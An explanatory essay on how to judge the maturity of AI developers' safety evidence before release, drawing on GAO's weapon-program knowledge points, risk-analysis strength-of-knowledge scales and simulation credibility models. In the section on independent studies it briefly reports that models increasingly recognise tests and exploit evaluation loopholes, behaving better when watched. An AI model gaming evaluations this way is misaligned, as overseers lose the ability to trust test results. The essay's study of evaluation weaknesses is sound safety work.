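# Assessing the maturity of developers' safety evidence before an AI model is released

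## How risky a model is and how much is known about it

Safety evidence is the test results, analyses and records that an AI developer offers to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Its maturity is how complete, well tested and relevant it is for the decision at hand, which is usually whether to release the model. The people who make that decision usually work for the company that built the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found no established way to check before release whether a developer is right to judge a risk acceptable.

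### Tests, safeguards and the documents that describe them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least about as capable as the best of its day. Testing one is hard partly because it has no single job. The same model can draft a contract, repair software and operate a computer. Developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what people can stop it from doing. An evaluation might measure how much the model helps a biology student who wants to make a known weapon, or how often it lies when given instructions that encourage lying. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get past the model's safeguards as an attacker would. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter on its answers, a limit on who gets access, or protection of its files against theft.

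Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two are the same model, one with stricter safeguards than the other. Anthropic tested it in seven areas, including catastrophic risks, hacking skill, responses to harmful requests, and alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outsiders for some.

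Developers run tests like these under a safety framework, a published policy on how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from all its frontier models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the testing organisation METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company should add protection, and nine state conditions under which the company would halt a release. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra after strengthening the protections. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

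A model report describes one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies publish these reports under names such as "system card" and "risk report", and they go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) noted that Anthropic's August 2026 report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap he would have thought fine a year earlier but now found quite long.

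A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year, and the rest of the document has to show that the risk is that low. A model report can list hundreds of results without making any such argument. A developer also can't just point out that it followed its own framework, since the safety case must explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

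### The size of a risk and the strength of the knowledge behind it

Risk is usually defined as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but some risk analysts think this definition is incomplete. In *Out of sight but still in mind*, Derbyshire and Aven (2024) use a three-part description of risk: the consequences that analysts have specified, a measure of how uncertain those consequences are (often a probability), and the knowledge on which both rest. They argue that a probability can mislead without the third part. A very low probability is a poor reason to ignore a possible disaster if little knowledge supports the estimate.

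Suppose the developers of two models each report a 1 in 10,000 chance that their model will cause a severe accident in its first year of use. One developer based its estimate on a single week of tests by its own staff. The other can cite many independent studies, by different teams using different methods, that all arrive at about the same figure. On a chart of risks, the two models would be at the same point.

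Neither figure comes from counting accidents, because neither model is in use yet. Each comes from an argument: these tests, plus these assumptions, imply this probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a figure is really the probability of the accident if the argument is sound. Write X for the accident and A for "the argument is sound". Then the probability that a reviewer actually wants is

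P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts that probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

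The same formula gives different results for the two models, as rough guesses for the inputs are enough to show. Suppose a week of in-house tests has a 1 in 10 chance of resting on a serious mistake, and that if it does, the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 100. The overall chance of a severe accident is then 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00109, which is about 1 in 900. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, the possibility that the tests were wrong. If the other model has only three studies, each with the same 1 in 10 chance of a serious mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of a severe accident falls to 0.00011, or about 1 in 9,100, which is close to the 1 in 10,000 the developer reported.

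A 1 in 10 chance of serious error may even be too low an estimate for a week of hurried tests in a young field. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that the top journals get, even though these papers have been peer reviewed. They treat retractions as a lower bound on serious error.

The studies need to be independent, because ten studies that share a blind spot can all fail at once. AI tests may well share one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have increasingly come to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, many good results may be little stronger evidence than one. A reviewer who is given many studies should therefore ask what could have made all of them wrong.

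A fair objection to this arithmetic is that the week of tests might have overstated the danger. Ord and colleagues concede that estimates can err in this direction, but reply that when the reported figure is extremely low, almost any correction raises it. That reply is weaker at 1 in 10,000 than at one in a billion, and someone who thinks the first model is probably harmless could put different guesses into the formula and get a lower answer.

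Even then, the two models should be treated differently. Another month of testing could raise or lower the first model's figure a lot, so waiting is likely to be useful. It would change the second model's figure very little. The remaining question for that model is whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is acceptable given what the model is good for, which is a value judgment.

Developers' own ratings can conflate how risky a model is with how much is known about it. In the corrected June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) described the alignment risk as "very low". In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from Mythos 5.1 as "low", even though the newer model had done better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity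 evaluations. The change was sensible, but anyone who saw only the word "low" could not tell whether the model had got worse or the company had become less sure.

The September card is clearer about another result. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart and used simulated people as targets. This classification describes the quality of the evidence and leaves the level of risk open.

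Mature evidence can also show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's finding that Astra has a dangerous hacking ability is fairly definite, and more certainty about it would not make the model safer.

### The burden of proof

When the evidence is thin, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. One rule allows release unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, while another requires the developer to show first that it is safe enough. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is conclusive, but they can differ in cases like the model with one week of tests. If those tests found nothing alarming, the first rule would allow release and the second would not.

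The second rule is called "affirmative safety". *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that they keep particular risks below set thresholds. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. The proposal follows the example of nuclear power, where a reactor design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests thresholds of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock, purely as illustrations and without giving the period they cover. The evidence could come from the model's outputs, its internal workings and how it was trained, as well as from the company's information security, emergency plans and other practices.

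One argument for this rule concerns who holds the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, takes it from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* proceedings between New Zealand and France at the International Court of Justice. When the damage may be irreversible and the party threatening it holds most of the relevant facts, it makes sense for that party to carry the burden of proof. AI developers fit this description well, because they know what went into training and what went wrong along the way, while outsiders mostly do not.

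Another argument is that a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may not be low even when testers find none, since testers with little access or time often miss flaws. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on the *Challenger* space shuttle. Earlier flights had landed safely despite unexpected damage to the seals, but this did not guarantee that the next launch would be safe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that requiring developers to prove safety first gives them a reason to release in phases, which makes oversight easier.

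The first objection to strict affirmative safety is that developers may be unable to meet the standard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) supports the standard but acknowledges that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible before developers train them. It quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which described affirmative evidence of a model's safety as "generally not possible today". If that is right, the rule would effectively ban these models until safety science improves. Some supporters would accept such a ban, but they should say so explicitly.

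A rule that blocks a model's release also holds back any benefits it would have brought to medicine or research. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A demanding standard can also produce paperwork without improving safety. Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases, but acknowledge that critics think these give false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work.

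*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay, considers the objection that a rule against small chances of huge disasters would forbid nearly anything, as long as someone could imagine a big enough disaster. The essay calls this a reasonable point and relies on expertise to separate the serious warnings from the rest. Thresholds partly answer the objection, since a developer who must get the risk below 1 in 100,000 does not have to reach zero. But they bring back the problem of the two models in a worse form. Nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risk that precisely, so a developer could claim to meet the threshold with an argument whose own chance of being wrong is far larger than 1 in 100,000.

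The affirmative rule looks strongest where a mistake would be irreversible and weakest where no available test could satisfy it, and both conditions may hold for the most capable models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* mentions a softer reading of the precautionary principle, on which uncertainty justifies restrictions but does not require them. Some companies have already voluntarily behaved roughly this way. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

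### Why the moment before release matters

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a filter for every user at once or withdraw the model. It can do neither with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Websites that host the weights can remove them, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it, share it, or retrain it to remove the safeguards. If the developer publishes a fix, users can choose not to install it.

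The same gap in the evidence is therefore more serious when a developer releases a model's weights than when it keeps the model on its own servers. If the model with one week of tests stays on the company's servers, the company could open it to a few hundred users, watch what happens and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This early use would add to the evidence, though withdrawing the model wouldn't undo any harm already done. If the company posts the weights instead, it can do little about a serious problem it discovers a month later. The capabilities released this way can be substantial, since Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

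In either case, reviewers cannot wait for certainty. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model is in actual use. Some of the best evidence arrives only after people start using a model, but for open-weight models, the last chance to act comes before then. Reviewers therefore have to decide with partial knowledge, and they need a way to judge whether they know enough. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has faced a similar problem with unfinished weapons. Since 2003, it has compared what weapons developers know with best practice.

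Assessing the maturity of a developer's safety evidence requires a record of what the developer knows, a standard to compare it with, and a rule for what happens if the record falls short.

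## Comparing projected knowledge with best practice: the method used on US weapon programs

GAO designed its method to warn Congress about a weapon program while there was still time to change it. Programs often run over budget late, when engineers discover that something they had counted on does not work. GAO's auditors therefore ask program officials what they know at a few fixed checkpoints in development and what they expect to know by the later ones. The auditors compare the answers with what successful product developers know at the same stages, and call any shortfall a knowledge gap.

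### Where the standard came from

Around 1996, at the request of the Senate Committee on Armed Services, GAO began studying how commercial companies and the Department of Defense (DOD) develop new products. It was most interested in products that were more sophisticated than their predecessors but were developed in much less time and for less money. GAO's *Best Practices* (2002) describes how leading commercial companies kept each new product manageable by improving it in steps. They also confirmed that the design was stable, and later that the factory could build the product at an affordable cost, before making the decisions that depended on this knowledge.

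The next year GAO assessed 26 weapon programs against these findings in *Defense Acquisitions* (2003), the first of a yearly series. Every program had gone ahead with less knowledge than best practice calls for, although several came close.

The auditors based their standard on what successful companies did, and a study like this can't show whether many failed companies did the same things. The weapon programs gave GAO a rough comparison group, since many had skipped these steps and run into trouble, but a missile program differs from a car company in many other ways.

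### The three knowledge points

GAO calls its checkpoints "knowledge points". The first comes when DOD commits to developing a product. By then, the developer should have the technology, time and money to meet the customer's needs. GAO judges this mainly by whether every critical technology works in the setting where the armed forces will use it. A critical technology is, roughly, a new or newly applied technology that the weapon needs to function.

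GAO measures the maturity of a technology using technology readiness levels (TRLs), a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised. The scale starts with paper studies of feasibility and ends with a technology that is part of a finished product. At level 5, engineers have tested the main components together in a simulated setting. At level 6, they have demonstrated a prototype in a "relevant" environment, which can be a very realistic laboratory. At level 7, they have demonstrated a prototype in an operational environment, such as on an aircraft in flight. GAO wants every critical technology at level 7 before development starts, but accepts level 6 for satellites because few developers can test a prototype in space.

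DOD sets a lower standard than GAO. Its policy follows a federal statute that requires only a demonstration in a relevant environment, so development can begin at level 6. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019) examined 38 programs that had started development in earlier years. Most had met DOD's standard at the start but not GAO's. Twenty-four had met level 6, and three had met level 7.

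A readiness level also depends on the developer's intended use, and readiness scales for AI share this difficulty. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) gives two examples from the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors. The Army rated the technologies for one protective system as mature because it was already developing that system for an existing combat vehicle. The auditors pointed out that the existing vehicle was much larger than the new ones, so the technologies would first have to be made smaller. In February 2004, the Army also rated its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones as fully mature, mainly because air defence units had something similar. Seven months later it rated the same technology as very immature, because it had worked out that the equipment had to operate with NATO systems, which required a new device.

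The second knowledge point is the critical design review, about halfway through development. The design should be stable by then, and the indicator is that engineers have released at least 90% of their drawings to the people who will build the weapon.

The third knowledge point is the decision to start production. By then, all key manufacturing processes should be in statistical control, meaning they reliably turn out parts within the quality limits. GAO measures this with the process capability index. In its common form, the index is the distance from a process's average output to the nearer quality limit, divided by three standard deviations. Suppose a factory makes pins that should be 10 millimetres long, give or take 0.04. If the average is exactly 10 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the index is 0.04 / 0.03, or 1.33. The industry's rule of thumb is that a process scoring below 1.33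 cannot make parts consistently enough.

In 2005, GAO found that only two of 19 programs in or near production collected the data for this last index or planned to. It cautioned that the missing data meant only that nobody could check the factories' readiness against an objective standard, not that the factories were unready. Managers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft had complained in 2003 that GAO counted only this index, although their two manufacturers tracked many other measures. GAO replied that leading companies regard the index as the best indicator, and that the V-22 had gone into production without it and had quality problems.

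### How the chart works

GAO drew a chart for each program, with a line rising through the three knowledge points to show the desired level of knowledge and bars beneath it. The bar at development start had one block, for technology. GAO stacked a block for design on top at the design review, and a third for manufacturing at the production decision. For a future checkpoint, the program office could supply a forecast, which GAO drew as a dashed bar. A technology counted in full at level 7 and as half at level 6.

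Suppose the Navy wants to develop a missile with four critical technologies. The motor and the warhead are at level 7, the seeker that finds the target is at level 6, and the data link is at level 5. The program office expects the seeker to reach level 7 one year after development starts and the data link to reach it after three years. The design review is due after two and a half years, and the production decision after five. The table assumes that all four technologies count equally and that any technology below level 6 counts as zero.

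| Technology | Development start (attained) | Design review, year 2.5 (projected) | Production decision, year 5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | Level 7, counts 1 | Level 7, counts 1 | Level 7, counts 1 |
| Warhead | Level 7, counts 1 | Level 7, counts 1 | Level 7, counts 1 |
| Seeker | Level 6, counts 0.5 | Level 7, counts 1 | Level 7, counts 1 |
| Data link | Level 5, counts 0 | Level 6, counts 0.5 | Level 7, counts 1 |
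| Share of desired technology knowledge | 62.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

On the day the Navy commits its money, the attained knowledge is 37.5% short of best practice, though a manager who wants to start now can point to the last column, where the projected gap in technology is zero. Knowledge will also fall short at the design review, even if the engineers release every drawing on time, because the technology knowledge it builds on is still incomplete.

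The drawings would be less useful than they look, because some would show a missile built around an unfinished data link. If the finished link is heavier or runs hotter than the drawings assume, the engineers will have to redraw the parts around it, and the factory may have to change tools it has already bought. An early gap carries forward in GAO's scheme because a design cannot be stable while key technologies are immature, and production cannot be mature while the design is unstable.

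The 100% in the last column also depends on the accuracy of the program office's forecast. The Army started developing Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, in May 1997. More than seven years later, none of its three critical technologies was fully mature, and officials expected all three to be mature by the following June. The levels that programs reported were not much more reliable than the forecasts. In 2003, GAO said that in most cases it had not checked either the ratings or each program's choice of which technologies to call critical, so a program could improve its score by leaving a troublesome technology off the list.

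In the missile example, the chart gives the Navy a reason to act before it signs the contract. It could wait a year for the seeker, leave the new data link for a later version, or keep an older link ready as a backup. The Marine Corps had such a backup for an amphibious vehicle in the 2003 assessment. If the vehicle's new moving-map navigation failed, crews could still carry out the mission with existing equipment, though they would know less about where other vehicles were. GAO considered this chance to step in early the real value of the assessments. It also warned that a gap meant a higher risk of trouble but did not guarantee it, and that a program without gaps still carried some risk.

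### The F/A-22 and the JASSM

In the 2005 report, GAO contrasted two programs. The first was the F/A-22 Raptor, a stealth fighter that the Air Force began developing in 1991. Two of its three critical technologies, stealth and the integrated electronics, did not mature until several years later. At the design review in 1995, engineers had released 21% of the drawings, and it took them more than three years after that to reach GAO's standard. Parts ran short, workers did jobs out of sequence, and flight tests fell behind schedule. The tests then showed that the vertical tails moved too much and that parts of the aircraft overheated, so the engineers had to change the design again. The cost of the electronics rose by more than $801 million after 1997, mostly because of problems discovered late.

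The other program was the Joint Air-to-Surface Standoff Missile, or JASSM, which aircraft launch from beyond the range of enemy air defences. Its three critical technologies were new applications of existing ones, and its design was stable at the review. GAO reported that the program had "minimal cost increases or schedule delays".

Unit costs fit this description, rising by 116.5% for the F/A-22 fighter and 7.1% for the JASSM missile. The other figures fit it less well. Research and development costs rose by 47.3% for the F/A-22 and 39.2% for the JASSM. The time from program start to first usable weapons grew by 13.3% for the F/A-22 and 16.0% for the JASSM, although the F/A-22's delay was longer in months, at 27 against 12.

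The unit costs also exaggerate the contrast. Unit cost is the cost of the whole program, including research, divided by the number of weapons. The Air Force had cut its order from 648 fighters to 279, so each aircraft carried a bigger share of the research bill. The planned number of missiles had grown from 2,469 to 4,366, so each missile carried a smaller share. Dividing only the procurement cost by the planned quantity gives a rough idea of what each weapon cost to build. By that measure the fighter's cost rose by about 67% and the missile's by about 32%, which is more than a minimal increase. The fighter still did worse, and rising costs may be part of the reason its order shrank.

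The missile also kept failing tests. Of 15 operational tests, seven succeeded, five failed and three did not count. In the next round, three succeeded and three failed, and the Air Force suspended testing to find out why the missile was failing. By then, DOD had approved full-rate production. A review team concluded that the design was sound and recommended closer control of manufacturing quality at the suppliers.

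That recommendation supports GAO's case. The JASSM program had reached the first two knowledge points but entered production without confirming that its manufacturing processes were in control. Some of its later trouble seems to have come from manufacturing, the one area where the knowledge was missing.

### Whether gaps predicted trouble

In 2005, only 15% of the programs GAO assessed had started development with all their technologies mature. Development costs for these programs had risen by an average of 9% over the first full estimate, and their average delay was 7 months. For programs that started with immature technologies, the averages were 41% and 13 months. Programs with a stable design at the review had cost growth of 6%, against 46% for the others. The 6% figure excludes the V-22, which had met the standard for drawings but then went through significant design changes.

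Some forecasts held up well. The 2005 report warned that the Joint Strike Fighter (now F-35) program had entered development with all eight of its critical technologies immature and expected to finish only 35% of its drawing packages by the design reviews. At that point, its estimated total cost had risen by 8.2%. By 2019, according to GAO, the cost was 51% above the first estimate and the first usable aircraft had come 62 months late. In other cases, skipping recommended steps did not lead to higher costs. The KC-46 tanker program skipped the system reviews that should come before development, but its estimated cost had fallen by 16% by 2019.

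By 2018, when GAO began running statistical tests, it had expanded the three indicators into eight practices. For the first knowledge point, programs should bring all critical technologies to level 6, bring them to level 7, and hold a preliminary design review (a check on whether an early design can meet the requirements) before development starts. For the second, they should release 90% of the drawings and test a prototype of the whole system. For the third, they should bring manufacturing into statistical control, try out the critical processes on a pilot production line, and test a prototype that matches the production model in its intended environment.

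GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2018) describes the first analysis as exploratory. The auditors took 15 programs that had passed all three knowledge points and, for each practice, compared the average results of programs that had followed it with those that had not. Three practices stood out: technologies at level 6, an early preliminary design review, and 90% of drawings on time. Durbin and Walker's slide presentation of GAO's results, also titled *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2018), reports that cost increases were 56 to 63 percentage points lower for programs that had followed some or all of the three.

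GAO repeated the analysis with 17 programs in 2019 and with 21 in its *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020). The table shows average cost and schedule growth. The 2020 cost figures are for unit cost.

| Practice | 2019: followed | 2019: not followed | 2020: followed | 2020: not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preliminary design review | Cost −0.5%, schedule +33.5% | Cost +65.6%, schedule +80.5% | Cost −13.1%, schedule +11.6% | Cost +33.6%, schedule +46.3% |
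| Technologies at level 6 before development | Cost −5.4%, schedule +21.5% | Cost +24.0%, schedule +42.8% | Not among the significant practices | Not among the significant practices |
| 90% of drawings by critical design review | 2018 result not confirmed | 2018 result not confirmed | Cost −5.5%, schedule +10.3% | Cost +45.1%, schedule +50.3% |
| Whole-system prototype test by critical design review | Not among the significant practices | Not among the significant practices | Schedule +13.3% | Schedule +43.2% |

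These differences are large and all in the same direction, but only the early design review passed in all three years. The result for drawings passed in 2018 and 2020 but not in 2019. Technology readiness, the indicator GAO has relied on longest, no longer passed in 2020.

Results this unsteady are expected with such small samples. If the cost of one program in a group of eight triples, that program alone adds 25 percentage points to the group's average cost growth. In 2019 GAO also made 16 comparisons, testing eight practices against two outcomes, at a 90% confidence level, down from 95% the year before. At 90%, about one comparison in ten will look significant by chance when there is no real difference, so one or two such results would be unsurprising. GAO reported four significant differences, which is more than chance would suggest, but not by a wide margin. The 2019 analysis was also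 not an independent check on the 2018 one, because GAO had added only two programs to the earlier set.

Nobody assigned the programs to follow these practices at random, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. A weapon that recombines existing parts starts with mature technologies, and it will probably also stay near its budget because it is easier to build. The JASSM and the F/A-22 differed in this way. Competent managers may also both hold early reviews and control costs. A comparison of averages cannot separate these explanations from the effect of the knowledge itself.

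Comparing one program before and after a change avoids part of this problem. In 2000, GAO reported that the Theater High Altitude Area Defense, a missile defence system, relied on whole-system tests to discover problems, and that this had nearly led to its cancellation. The program then switched to testing components early, with time between tests to learn from them, and the 2003 assessment found that it had made significant progress. This is better evidence than a comparison between a fighter and a missile, though it is only one case and the program changed several things at once.

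GAO's way of measuring cost growth may also make well-prepared programs look better than they are. GAO measures growth from the first full cost estimate, which generally dates from the start of development. A program that first spends three years on its technologies makes that estimate with three more years of knowledge. The estimate will probably be closer to the final cost, so the measured growth will be smaller even if the weapon ends up costing the same. The statistics may therefore show that early knowledge makes programs more predictable, without showing that it makes them cheaper. Predictability still helps Congress plan a budget, and it would help a regulator who has to rely on a developer's forecasts.

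The outcomes in all these studies are cost and delay. GAO did not test whether programs with smaller gaps had fewer accidents. Cost overruns are common and easy to count, so the auditors can check their method against new results every year. Anyone using it to judge the risk of a rare disaster would have very few results to check it against.

A developer can also know a great deal about a product that turns out not to be worth having. GAO's blog post *20 Years of Assessing DOD's Weapon Programs* (2022) used the Army's Mobile Protected Firepower vehicle as its good example. The vehicle's managers had analysed the schedule and technological risks before they started, and they completed a prototype within five years. The bad example was the Air-launched Rapid Response Weapon, a hypersonic missile whose managers had not done this analysis and were nearly a year behind. The Army later named its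 vehicle the M-10 Booker, then cancelled the program in 2025 as part of an effort to stop buying obsolete, ineffective or redundant systems. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) lists the M-10 among three programs that ended or faced termination after long development troubles.

### The same gaps in 2026

The 2026 report, published in July, was GAO's 24th annual assessment. It covered 104 programs that DOD expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. The average time to deliver a major weapon had risen to just over 12 years.

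DOD now sends many programs down a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which it intends them to complete in five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that took this route between 2018 and 2025 had started with immature technologies, meaning level 6 or lower. Some were at level 3 or 4. Seven of eight programs still on the route had technologies that needed more work before use in the field.

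The true number may be higher than 18, because eleven programs had started since 2018 without identifying any critical technologies, so none of their technologies could be counted as immature. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program identified its critical technologies only this year, seven years after it joined the fast route, and several were immature.

GAO's example of success was the F-15EX fighter, which started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so this is another case in which the program with mature technology was also easier to carry out.

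The fast route exists partly to build prototypes, which is a normal way to mature a technology. Still, GAO recommended that DOD require programs on fast routes either to begin with mature technologies or to develop the immature ones outside the program before it starts, and DOD agreed.

In 2002, GAO recommended that DOD require programs to have 90% of their drawings before moving to the next phase. DOD agreed, but its revised policy of May 2003 mentioned completed drawings only as evidence decision makers could use, not as a requirement. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. Reports over the next two decades showed many programs missing the standard. Of the 35 programs in the 2019 assessment that had held a critical design review, 17 had not released 90% of their drawings by the time of that review.

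GAO can audit, publish and recommend, but it cannot stop a program. DOD officials decide whether a program moves to the next phase, and Congress decides whether to fund it. GAO has still had some influence. Congress put many of its recommendations into a 2009 law on weapons buying, and DOD's policy came to call for a preliminary design review before development. But the official in charge can waive that review. Seventeen of the 38 programs that GAO examined in 2019 had started development without it.

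GAO had no veto and reported the same gaps for more than 20 years, but a veto might not have closed them. Some officials disagreed with the standard. The Army told GAO in 2005 that it found the risk in Future Combat Systems acceptable as long as it could estimate that the technologies would work in a relevant environment by the design review. Others may have wanted a weapon soon and been willing to pay for the overruns. GAO wrote in 2003 that various pressures lead managers to underestimate difficulties, and those pressures would also affect anyone with a veto. GAO's reports did put the gaps on record and warn Congress about them.

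Over the same period GAO changed its standard for best practice. In 2023 it published a study of 14 leading companies, chosen for their rankings and awards, reputation for innovation, and financial record. These companies design, test and deliver in repeated cycles, and let requirements change as they learn. They first build a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that customers would find useful, and then improve it. By 2026 GAO was comparing weapon programs with these practices and found that most did not fully follow them.

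This is very different from GAO's position in 2003, when it wrote that programs reach the knowledge points in sequence. In 2026 it criticised DOD for "rigid, sequential processes" and for holding programs to requirements fixed years in advance. Software is one reason for the change. Modern weapons combine hardware and software so closely that GAO now wants teams to develop the two together, and a count of engineering drawings provides little information about code. In 2019, 33 of 45 programs had already identified software as a risk, and 30 did not track software costs.

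GAO's new standard overlaps with the old one. The companies in the 2002 study also improved their products in steps, and GAO still wants technologies at level 7 before development begins. But a program that fixed all its requirements at the start and then released its drawings on time would have done well on GAO's chart in 2005, whereas in 2026 GAO would count the fixed requirements against it.

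## Scales for grading how good the evidence is

Safety evidence for an AI model rarely comes in units that a reviewer can count, as GAO's auditors could count engineering drawings. A developer can truthfully write "we tested it for biological risk" after its staff spent an afternoon questioning the model or after an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people. To tell such cases apart, a reviewer needs fixed criteria and a rule for turning them into a grade. Risk analysts and engineers who work with computer simulations wrote such scales long before AI researchers did.

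### Strength of knowledge

In 2009, Roger Flage and Terje Aven proposed rating the knowledge behind a risk estimate on four aspects. The table paraphrases their criteria, which *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) quotes at length.

| Aspect | Strong knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Very reasonable | Strong simplifications |
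| Data | Plenty, and reliable | None, or unreliable |
| Expert opinion | Broad agreement | Lack of agreement |
| Understanding of the phenomena | Good, with models that predict accurately enough | Poor, with no models or models that predict badly |

Knowledge counts as strong only if it meets all four criteria in the middle column. It is weak if any entry in the last column applies, and moderate otherwise. A later version, summarised on the practitioner blog *Assessing the Strength of Knowledge*, adds thorough examination of the knowledge as a fifth criterion.

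The grade can change a decision. In one 2013 application, analysts sorted possible events into high, medium and low risk by probability and consequence. They then moved an event up one category if the knowledge behind its rating was moderate or weak.

The original wording left room for dispute. Suppose the assumptions are reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict badly. One reviewer could call this knowledge weak because it meets two of the conditions for weak knowledge, while another could call it moderate because it seems to lie between the extremes. In 2017, Flage and Aven proposed that the reviewer grade each aspect separately as strong, moderate or weak, and use the lowest grade as the overall grade. This removes the ambiguity about how to combine the grades, but it is severe. Of the 81 possible combinations of grades for the four aspects, one is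 strong overall, 15 are moderate and 65 are weak.

Goerlandt and Reniers think the rule can give the wrong answer. An analyst who has strong data, strong expert agreement and reasonable assumptions, but uses no model, gets an overall grade of strong. If the same analyst adds a crude model as an extra check, the grade drops to weak, even though the original support for the conclusion is unchanged. They also doubt that two reviewers will interpret a phrase like "much reliable data" in the same way.

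Some analysts have tried to make the ratings more exact. *A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge supporting risk assessment* describes a method that splits assumptions, data and understanding into smaller parts and computes a number from them. It isn't clear how much these ratings improve decisions. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, calls for more debate about how well the ratings work in national risk reports.

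### Credibility scales for computer models

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, relies on simulations for situations that its engineers cannot test. In 2007, William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano of Sandia published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. It has six elements:

- how faithfully the simulation represents the shape and parts of the real system
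- how well its equations capture the physics
- whether the code is free of programming errors
- how large the numerical errors are
- how well the results match experiments
- how thoroughly the team has analysed the uncertainties

Reviewers score each element from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the team relies on judgment and has checked little, and a 1 means it has made some informal checks. A 2 requires formal checks with some independent review, and a 3 requires independent review of essentially all the checks. For the comparison with experiments, a 3 also requires experiments under conditions directly relevant to the intended use, no matter how well the results agree.

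The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a different approach in its January 2025 draft guidance, which sets out seven steps for companies that use AI models to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company states the question the model should help answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that role.

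Model risk in the third step depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants a model to pick the trial participants who can safely go home after taking a drug that has caused life-threatening reactions. Nothing else informs that choice and a mistake could kill someone, so the model risk is high and the company needs rigorous evidence. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can collect more, add controls, or bring in other information so that the decision relies less on the model.

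The draft does not cover frontier model releases, but its third step would be useful for them. A moderately good study may be enough when it is one of many reasons to think a release is safe, but it is far from enough when it is the only reason.

### RAIL and its rules against inflation

Three groups published scales for AI systems in 2026. None designed its scale for judging whether a frontier model is safe to release, but each had to solve problems that would also arise in designing such a scale.

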